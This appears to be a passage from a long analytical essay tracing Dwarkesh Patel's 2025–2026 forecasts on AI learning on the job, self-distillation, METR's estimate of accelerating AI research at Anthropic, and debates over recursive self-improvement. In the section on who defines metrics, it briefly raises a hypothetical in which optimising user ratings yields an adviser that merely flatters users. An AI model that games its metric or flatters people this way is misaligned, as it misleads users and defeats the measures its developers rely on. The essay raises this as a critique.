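The estimate is fragile, though, because a small error in the exponent changes it greatly. If reinforcement learning needs 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the estimate falls from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin" and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

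Ord's calculation also describes the methods behind o1 and o3, and companies have strong reasons to find better ones. Sutskever suggested value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. If a value function indicated after a thousand steps that an approach wouldn't work, the model could learn from that without waiting for a final score. Patel replied that DeepSeek had reported difficulty judging half-finished reasoning, and Sutskever told him he had too little faith in deep learning.

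Patel had a stronger point when he said that nobody had a good public trend for RLVR. This is a sound objection to extrapolating from o1 to AGI, but it applies equally to predicting that gains from reinforcement learning will run out, as he did using Ord's figure.

### The dates at the end of 2025

Patel expected AGI in "the next decade or two", but didn't give a probability or a median. Taken literally, the phrase means before 2036 or before 2046, which is compatible with the 60% chance by 2040 in his book. It sounds later than "this decade or bust", his phrase from June, and he now also expected that companies would still not have AGI in 2030.

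He predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. But he thought human-level learning might take "another 5 to 10 years". That means 2030 to 2035 counting from the essay, or about a year later counting from the first release. In June he had put even odds on 2032, which falls inside either range, so he had gained new arguments from the autumn's interviews without clearly changing his date.

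He expected the improvement to be gradual, as it had been with in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3, so he doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market. He thought its competitors would use the product, work out the method and copy it, as they had with earlier advances.

Patel's optimism about the long run came partly from his June argument about what AI learners could do by pooling their experience. He added that the best knowledge workers contribute far more than the median one, while copies of a model are all about equally good at any given time. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore overestimates its economic value at first. When models match the best people, every copy will be that good, and Patel thought the effect could be explosive.

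## January to October 2026: whether on-the-job learning is needed at all

In 2025 Patel argued about how long AI would take to learn on the job. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that AI might not need to. Amodei expected his "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years and thought existing methods might be enough to produce it.

### Amodei's case for doing without it

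Patel began by asking, as he had in December, why companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use Slack if the models would soon learn on the job.

Amodei answered by comparing this training to pretraining. As he remembered it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, which amounted to a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. On this view, a model that has practised enough different tasks should manage new ones. A company would build a Slack environment mainly to add one more example to thousands of others, rather than to teach Slack.

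Patel had left this possibility out of his December dilemma. Amodei said Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. He still had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel then asked when an AI would match one of his video editors after six months on the job. Amodei thought a sufficiently capable AI could learn most of what an editor knows before starting work. It would go through old interviews and past edits, read reactions on Twitter and ask Patel's staff questions. He saw unreliable computer use as the main obstacle.

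Patel replied that he still hired people for tasks that involved only text. He said models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, but he had no way to help them improve. In June 2025 he had given them five out of ten across his three tasks. Both scores are rough, but if they are accurate enough to compare, models had improved at his work without learning from him, because developers had released better ones. Further releases might raise the score to nine in the same way.

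The two men also drew opposite conclusions from programming. Amodei said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and few people complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that, if so, a model could learn, by reading, what a new employee takes six months to absorb.

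Amodei's answer is convincing for knowledge that someone has written down, but it doesn't establish how much of a video editor's knowledge has been written down. An edit history shows that an editor cut two minutes from an interview, but not whether they cut the passage because it was dull, wrong or too similar to last week's episode.

Patel also doubted that AI had helped programmers as much as they thought. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers believed AI had made them more productive, while their output had fallen by about 20%. Amodei said the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up means a year's work takes ten months, which is useful but far from an AI that can do the whole job.

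Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, sided mostly with Amodei. He bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks if someone gave it as much attention over six months as a new editor would get, though it would need copious notes and continual supervision. He also asked what would happen to a model's learning when its developer replaced the model every two months. A successor can read its predecessor's notes but can't inherit changes to the old model's weights so easily, which makes notes more attractive than Patel had allowed.

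### Six months of work in a context window

Patel returned to the question in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He probably wrote it around the middle of 2026, since it quotes the February interview and looks ahead to the end of 2027. It starts with a strong version of the argument against his position.

Models may be a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a developer pays for the extra training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Customers care about how quickly a model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a company could put six months of experience into the model's context window without changing its weights.

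Whether it would fit depends on what counts as experience. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. An employee who spent all of them reading at 250 words a minute would read 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens. Patel estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so a recording of the employee's screen for those 1,000 hours would use about a billion tokens.

Patel put Llama 3's memory use at 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, serving one customer would take 6.4 terabytes of working memory for the reading and 320 terabytes for the screen recording. Newer designs can greatly compress this memory, and Amodei had called longer context windows an engineering problem rather than a research problem. When Patel told him that models got worse as their contexts grew, Amodei suggested that developers might be training models on shorter contexts than customers were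 later sold.

Patel didn't think the architecture was the main bottleneck either. He doubted that training on checkable tasks would teach a model everything it needed, and he thought it wasteful to lose what the model learned in each session.

### Why a checkable task may still be hard to train on

Patel thought computer use had progressed much more slowly than coding, even though a program can check whether the right item was ordered as easily as it can check whether code passes its tests. He gave several reasons, including a shortage of image data, but thought people underrated one that he called *grindability*. Besides checkable answers, reinforcement learning needs tasks that many copies of a model can attempt at once, from exactly the same starting point, as often as the developer likes.

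Coding lets an agent attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. A developer can remove a feature from a program, make a thousand identical copies and have an agent try to restore the feature in each. If 3% succeed, the developer can compare 30 successes with 970 failures, and the differences between them come from what the agents did. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Even if it didn't, prices and stock would change between attempts.

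Developers can get around this by building copies of Amazon, Gmail or Slack. Patel said building them took a lot of labour, but he expected computer use to improve rapidly once AI could build accurate copies itself. Rebuilding a complex application would also be good coding practice. Progress in computer use was only relatively slow. Amodei told Patel that scores on a standard computer-use test had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter, and agents have since passed the human score on its short tasks.

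Patel's harder examples were winning court cases, trading profitably, helping a candidate win an election and starting a business. Nobody can build a copy of a jury or an electorate, and a founder may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, with no way to go back and try the other option. Reinforcement-learning researchers already knew this as the problem of environments that change and can't be reset. Patel argued that in such fields a learner has to learn a lot from very few attempts.

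But people don't get a thousand attempts at an election either. Lyndon Johnson, one of Patel's examples, was good at politics partly because he applied what he had learned elsewhere, and the AI companies are betting that models will do the same. Patel imagined putting a heavily trained model in the 1948 Texas Senate race, or giving it $100 million in 2002 to build SpaceX. He called its chances an open empirical question.

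His evidence that it would fail was thin. He took Amodei's remark about context lengths as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't carry over well to long ones, and admitted that he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, because Amodei had said only that a model might do worse on texts longer than those it was trained on. That is a much narrower failure than being unable to apply its skills to a new field.

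### Putting a session's lessons into the weights

Patel's other complaint holds even if models become very capable within a session. By his estimate, AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for customers, and the models learn nothing from it. A model can learn what its users want and which mistakes it keeps making only through real work. He compared this to giving a graduate student more and more case studies but never an internship.

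He thought these lessons had to go into the model's weights eventually. People get better at a job by keeping a few general lessons rather than remembering every conversation word for word, and he thought this compression was part of how they learned to generalise.

Ordinary training changes the weights too slowly to learn from one customer. Patel's example was Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, a volume one office will never produce, and all of them train it for the same objective.

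The remedy he found most promising is *on-policy self-distillation*, which uses one model as both student and teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* gives the procedure for reasoning problems, and it works much the same way here. Let *x* be a task, *c* everything the model has picked up in a long session, and *y* an answer that the model writes without seeing *c*. At each token *n* of that answer, the developer calculates two sets of probabilities for what should come next:

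student: *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

teacher: *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *c*, earlier tokens)

Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the model has learned during the week that a firm files its invoices by client. The teacher might give "client" a 90% probability at the point where the answer names the folder, while the student gives it only 20%, so training changes the weights to raise the student's probability. The weights barely change for a word like "the" if both already give it a 95% probability.

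Self-distillation lets a model learn without a final score that a program can check, and gives it a signal at every token instead of one reward for a whole week's work. The model also doesn't have to memorise the transcript. Patel had come to see some value in the thin signal from reinforcement learning that Karpathy complained about in 2025, because reinforcement learning changes little of the model and so overwrites less of what it already knows. He hoped self-distillation would keep this advantage.

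The evidence on self-distillation is mixed. In *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) presented it as a way for models to learn continually from arbitrary data. The interview *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training* describes a version that let one model learn several skills in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that on-policy self-distillation reduced accuracy on competition maths by up to 17% in relative terms across five reasoning models. Accuracy fell further when the teacher had more information that the student lacked. They linked the losses to points where a solution could reasonably go several ways. A teacher with extra information has less reason to explore the alternatives, and a student that copies it may not explore them when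 it needs to.

A week of office experience contains a lot of extra information, so this is a bad sign for Patel's proposal. But learning how a firm files its invoices is different from solving a competition problem, and the method may work better for facts and preferences than for reasoning.

Patel also suggested a more speculative method, which he called *dreaming*. A model would build a simulation of its user's work and practise there, so that a few real experiences could produce thousands of simulated ones. He pointed to EfficientZero, which would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. For every step in the real game, EfficientZero simulates dozens of games. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and any errors in the model's understanding of its user would carry over into the simulation.

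Patel then described how this might look at the end of 2027. An agent works alongside a user for a week, and if the user gives it a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned. By then, he wrote, experience after release would be the main way AI improves.

One rating for a whole week is a crude filter. An agent that did good work but also picked up a bad habit would get a thumbs up, and the model would learn both.

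The 2027 date is more striking than the method, because in December 2025 Patel had expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. The 2027 scenario doesn't strictly conflict with that forecast, since it doesn't require a model to learn as well as a person and he gave no probability for it. But he now had specific techniques in mind, whereas in June 2025 he had seen no obvious way for models to learn on the job.

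### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Amodei had hinted at something similar in August 2025, and in the February interview he said there was a "good chance" of it happening within a year or two.

Researchers already had designs to build on. Transformer describes Google's Titans, which attaches a small memory module to a larger frozen model. The module changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Richard Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though this is a founder's hope published on an investor's website.

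Some products do update their models' weights from use. In September 2026 Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described to Patel how Cursor updates its Composer model. Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Cursor tests a new version every five hours and releases it if it has improved. This is continual learning in the narrow sense, but it improves a shared product rather than teaching the model one customer's job.

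O'Neill said that after several hundred small updates for a single company or task, both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation made a model lose general abilities it had learned earlier. He said reinforcement learning preserved those abilities better but, for the same reason, added little new knowledge. His account qualifies the claim about learning skills in sequence, since a method can work for a few rounds of training and still fail after hundreds. It also qualifies his own company's claim that continual learning for specialised tasks is "essentially solved".

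Notes have meanwhile become more useful, including to Patel's own team. In a sponsor's message with the September episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said his team used an agent called Grok Bot as a producer. It reads a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him its best candidates for clips. This is an advertisement, and Patel still reviews the clips and employs editors. But picking clips was one of his three original tasks, and he had written months earlier that a model can't build up new skills by passing itself notes. A file of preferences may not amount to a skill, but it addresses part of his complaint.

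With weeks left in 2026, Douglas's prediction looks wrong in the narrow sense. In September, O'Neill and the other guests spoke of the problem as unsolved. They expected new model versions to come out weekly, then daily, then hourly, and thought only hourly releases would really count as a solution. In November, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) defended his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 but still referred to "the basic learning capabilities that these models lack". In the wide sense, whether the prediction was right depends on whether the person judging it accepts good notes and long contexts as a solution.

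### Can AI automate research first?

In December Patel had called it "super implausible" that automated researchers might discover how to learn on the job, but by September he was arguing for a similar idea.

His guests that month were O'Neill, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Patel asked them to imagine that it was 2036 and superintelligence had not transformed the world, and to give the most likely technical reason, leaving aside war and regulation.

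Millidge thought it unlikely that AI would excel at every benchmark and practice environment but still struggle in the real world while continual learning remained unsolved. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes everyone and then seems dumb after about a month, and said this might repeat more often than people expect. He pointed out that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times as productive, because its weaker judgement holds the work back.

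O'Neill compared AI progress to Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers sustained through a series of separate inventions. Reinforcement learning had kept AI progress going when pretraining began to give diminishing returns, and he wasn't sure that today's models could come up with the next invention needed.

According to Zhang, Patel asked whether that next invention would be harder than everything researchers had found since 2012. He thought that if progress continued as it had since then, it would be strange for AI not to come to dominate people at research and development.

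He also drew an analogy with chess. The ratings of chess programs have risen steadily since the 1980s, but the best humans went from always beating them to never beating them. AI might likewise have little economic effect until it surpasses people, and a large effect soon afterwards.

The chess rating system, Elo, shows what this analogy leaves open. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of:

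1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A program 400 points behind scores about 9%, and one 400 points ahead scores about 91%. Going from one to the other takes 16 years at 50 points a year, but only two at 400. In the analogy, steady improvement can reverse the results, but how soon depends on the rate of improvement, which is what they disagreed about. Research may also lack a single scale like this. Schulman argued that a model can be far ahead of people at one part of the work and still be held up by another.

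Patel took O'Neill's objection seriously. He suggested that nobody in 2014 would have thought of getting better at next-word prediction as the way to make progress, and that an AI might miss the next such goal too. Schulman supported this by recalling that in OpenAI's early days, people there suspected that predicting text would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts would be lost in the noise. Millidge thought the hard part would be building an AI that could choose its own goals, judge the results and choose new goals for a long time without going off course.

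Patel had asked for the case against superintelligence, so some of his resistance was part of his job as an interviewer. He had also recently debated recursive self-improvement with Ryan Greenblatt, in the episode that *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* discusses. He cited Greenblatt to the September guests. Patel had argued both sides in the spring of 2025 too, but this time he defended the same position in his own name two months later.

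The guests ended with quick forecasts, which Zhang lists:

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can carry out a month-long office project with colleagues | About 1 year, but uneven | 3 years | 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 through a browser |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5–10 years |
| AI beats top experts at all cognitive work | 3–4 years | About 5 years, later in neglected fields | 5–10 years |

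(Zhang's introduction says that all three found a tenfold gain within two years credible, but O'Neill's own answer contradicts this.)

Schulman thought AI research would be among the easier jobs to automate because so much of it is code and maths. O'Neill thought that automating AI research was roughly equivalent to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to take longer, partly because so many tasks need continual learning and very long contexts. O'Neill was now closer than Patel to the position Patel had held in December 2025.

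## November 2026: superintelligence expected by 2030

Two months after arguing with Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, Patel gave dates for his new view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). He predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards, by 2030 but "plausibly as early as next year".

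Patel admitted that earlier in 2026 he would probably have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, which, counting from January, means 2031 or later. His forecast has moved by more than the one year between 2031 and 2030, because 2031 was roughly the earliest date he would have given and 2030 is now roughly the latest.

Patel wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous three months, after debating the question both on and off the podcast and watching AI improve at tasks with checkable answers. The first evidence he cites, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out eight days before the essay. It can't have started the change, because HotAir had quoted similar views from his interview with Cowen three weeks before METR published. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research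 and write parts of the essay.

### From mathematics to AI research

Patel's argument starts with how fast AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023, he recalled, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 models began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had tried. Then, in September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Patel said took it 88 hours. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. (The institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.)

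Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs, but that there was "very little evidence" it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this but argued that if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, it can do extraordinary things without them. But mathematicians had already posed that problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had published an exact statement of it in 2000. The main dispute about the essay is whether AI research can offer a model equally clear questions.

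Patel thought the ability to solve well-defined problems would matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for what it helps them understand, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains better models, even if nobody can explain why it works. Small improvements to a recipe can also add up, whereas a set of equally minor theorems might interest almost nobody. Suppose an automated researcher tests 1,000 small changes and finds 30 that each cut the compute required for training by 1%. If the savings combine, the company needs 26% less compute.

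His historical example was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas has a half-finished blog post about how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could make training more parallel and carry information across longer texts. Patel thinks AI is especially good at this kind of discovery because it can connect ideas from neighbouring fields and keep trying for a very long time.

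Hindsight makes the example look easier than it was. A researcher in 2015 could have combined known ideas in thousands of ways, and nobody knew which combination would work. An automated researcher could try many more of them than a person could, provided each test took little compute. The argument therefore holds only if small experiments can predict what will happen in a very large model.

Noah Smith, an economist, quotes the next steps of the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Patel wrote that wherever developers could check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it had gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He expected the same in AI research. Today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people, he estimated, and automated researchers would also work nights and weekends. Each would therefore do roughly 50 times as much work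 a week as a human researcher. A week has 168 hours, so compared with a 40-hour week the figure is:

10 × 168 / 40 = 42

That is close enough to 50, but it measures hours of work, not discoveries. An AI still has to wait a week for the results of a week-long experiment.

Patel also expected automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for reinforcement learning than existed at the time. In December 2025 he had treated the need to build such environments as a sign that AGI was far off.

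The last step in Patel's argument is from better research to general ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, his follow-up of 24 November, he said automated research would produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He pointed out that GPT-6 does basically everything much better than GPT-3, although it is still a narrow system. After another improvement of that size, he expected AI to be generally capable in the way people are, and on course to overtake them at everything.

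GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in September 2026, so he was forecasting progress at about six times the average speed of that period. He also assumed that one more improvement of this size would be enough. By his own reasoning in December, six years of progress in one year might still leave another ability missing, though researchers would discover the gap much sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

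METR's assessment is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

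METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before:

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
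| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

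The estimate relies partly on unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three of them, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributed its own higher estimate to including the newer models.

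The estimated growth rate also depends on where the trend line bends. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and tried other trend lines. The data fitted quite well if scores had jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, and then risen at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump matters for forecasts because a company can't gain again from the same increase in size. But 1.63 is still a considerable acceleration, and dprkay agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration.

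Patel's argument depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guessed about 80% but called this figure substantially uncertain. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have sped up by about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

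Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The 2025 study of developers that Patel had cited to Amodei is another reason to distrust self-reports.

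METR listed several reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterward look fast. But automating more research tasks could accelerate progress beyond METR's estimate.

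Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

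Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

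On the same day, METR published a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thought the doubling was already obvious and was surprised that it surprised so many people. He noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He argued that anyone who changed their forecast greatly because of the report had probably been ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a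 year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or researchers could hit a bottleneck.

Patel reported METR's result fairly but left out the range. A doubling is good evidence that AI already helps a leading company do research faster. The year he imagines would require progress at around six times its past speed, so even METR's central estimate would have to triple, and its lower figure of 1.3 would have to rise more than fourfold.

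### Claude's share of the work and OpenAI's spending on agents

Patel also cited figures that the companies had published about themselves. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic said it had used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the work was. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

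Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that Claude will take over the remaining tasks as quickly as it took over the first quarter of them. A company would normally hand over the easiest work first, so the last tasks could take much longer.

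OpenAI's figures are for spending on coding agents. The 10% of its researchers who use AI most each went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million a year per researcher. A company would hardly allow that unless it thought the agents were useful, but spending doesn't measure results. OpenAI could spend seven times as much to get twice as many results. The figures also leave out the other 90% of researchers.

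According to Noahpinion, Theo Jaffee used OpenAI's data to argue the opposite, because the data showed that AI couldn't yet fully automate even smaller research tasks. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both readings are reasonable, because OpenAI's researchers were using agents far more than before but still had to watch them.

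### Who defines the metrics?

Patel answered his critics in the November follow-up, a conversation with Max Farrens, his general manager. The most serious objection came from Cindy Wu, who had written on X that Patel was ignoring the hard part. Before an AI can improve on a metric, somebody has to define it so that the AI can't raise its score without getting better. Wu thought that turning vague goals into such metrics was most of the work of building AGI.

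For example, if the metric for a business adviser is users' ratings of its answers, an automated researcher could raise the ratings very efficiently but produce an adviser that only flatters users.

Patel replied that AI research already has measures that are hard to dispute. The most important is the *held-out loss*, a model's average error when it predicts text that developers kept out of its training data. Lowering that error is the purpose of pretraining, so he didn't think it was merely a stand-in for progress. He also suggested tests that don't depend on how a model works:

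- How quickly does it master a video game it has never seen?
- How many open mathematical problems can it solve?
- How fast could it work out general relativity if it had read only texts written before 1700?

These tests differ greatly in how much they would help an automated researcher. A video game gives a score after every attempt, so the researcher can tell whether a small change helped. Almost every model would score zero on the relativity test, so its scores would not show which changes helped. A text collection ending in 1700 also lacks the geometry Einstein used and the irregularity in Mercury's orbit that his theory explained, so even a brilliant learner might fail.

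Patel also replied that good learning methods work beyond the task researchers invented them for. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first tested reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding. This answers part of Wu's objection, since a narrow metric can lead to a general method. But researchers still had to judge which of many successful methods were worth scaling up, and the transformer example leaves out the methods that won on one benchmark but didn't work on other tasks.

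Patel had described a version of this problem earlier in 2026, in the notes to the episode *Terence Tao*. He wrote that checking a correct scientific idea can take decades or even millennia, and that the better theory may make worse predictions at first. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, but his model used circular orbits and was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one. An automated researcher that kept only changes that immediately lowered the loss might have rejected Copernicus's model. Patel raised a similar worry with O'Neill in September.

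The metrics he has chosen are probably good enough for improving existing methods but less convincing as a guide to a new one, which learning on the job may require.

Farrens then asked where the data would come from. Patel answered by describing a study he had done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. The computing for it cost between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000. They compared public pretraining datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model architectures from the same years and found that data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining. The main improvements were better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Patel said machine-learning researchers could do this work without being experts in any other field.

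If Patel and Han are right, an automated researcher could improve its pretraining data without help from doctors or lawyers. It could write a new filter, train a small model on the filtered text, measure the result and try again, a kind of repeated experiment that suits AI.

The study doesn't fully answer Wu's objection. It covers only pretraining, but her objection also applies to reinforcement learning, where companies still relied on experts' examples. The study also used public datasets, and the leading companies may have improved their private data in other ways.

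When a developer filters training data, a person still has to decide what the model should be good at. If the developer removes forum posts and keeps textbooks, the model will probably get better at predicting textbooks and worse at predicting forum posts. Whether the loss goes up or down then depends on which texts the developer held out for testing.

The study is also in some tension with the essay, in which Patel used the transformer, an architecture, to show how an AI might find a breakthrough. In the study, he found that architectures explained less of the progress since 2019 than data did. That could help his case, because improving a data filter takes less imagination than inventing a transformer.

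### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Other critics accept that AI can help with research but doubt that the process will keep accelerating. Noahpinion summarises several of them. In a September guest post there, Ramez Naam argued that AI had automated only short pieces of research and that each improvement in AI would speed up research by less than the one before. He concluded that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated. In a later post, he argued that large groups of agents working together were less effective than many people believed.

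Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made an economic version of the argument. In Smith's summary, they accepted that AI progress had accelerated but found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

Smith thought the dispute came down to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose that every time AI becomes twice as capable, it does twice as much research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Let *d* be the factor by which the research needed for each doubling grows. Each doubling then takes *d*/2 times as long as the one before:

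| Research needed for each new doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last (*d* = 1.5) | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| 3 times as much as the last (*d* = 3) | 12, 18, 27, 41 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. So Garicano and Imas could be right about ideas, and Patel could still be right about an intelligence explosion. The example leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow progress in either case.

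METR's report, which came out after Naam wrote, bears on two of his points. If METR is right about Anthropic's unreleased models, Naam was wrong that progress had not accelerated. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. METR also saw no evidence that shortages of compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details, so Naam can't check the evidence that would matter most to his argument.

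In Noahpinion, Smith raised a different objection, that people pay too much attention to the intelligence explosion. He expected AI to surpass people in most fields within relatively few years even if it kept improving at its current steady rate. He pointed out that in three years AI had gone from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counted that as an explosion. If Smith is right, Patel's forecast could come true by 2030 for reasons other than those Patel gave. The possibility of superintelligence in 2027 depends much more on automated research.

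### The video editor and the December objection

A reader called Jim said that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing like what the essay described, and he asked whether Patel had such a job. Patel replied that he did use AI daily, and he agreed with much of the complaint. He said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He added that he had been making this case for a year and a half.

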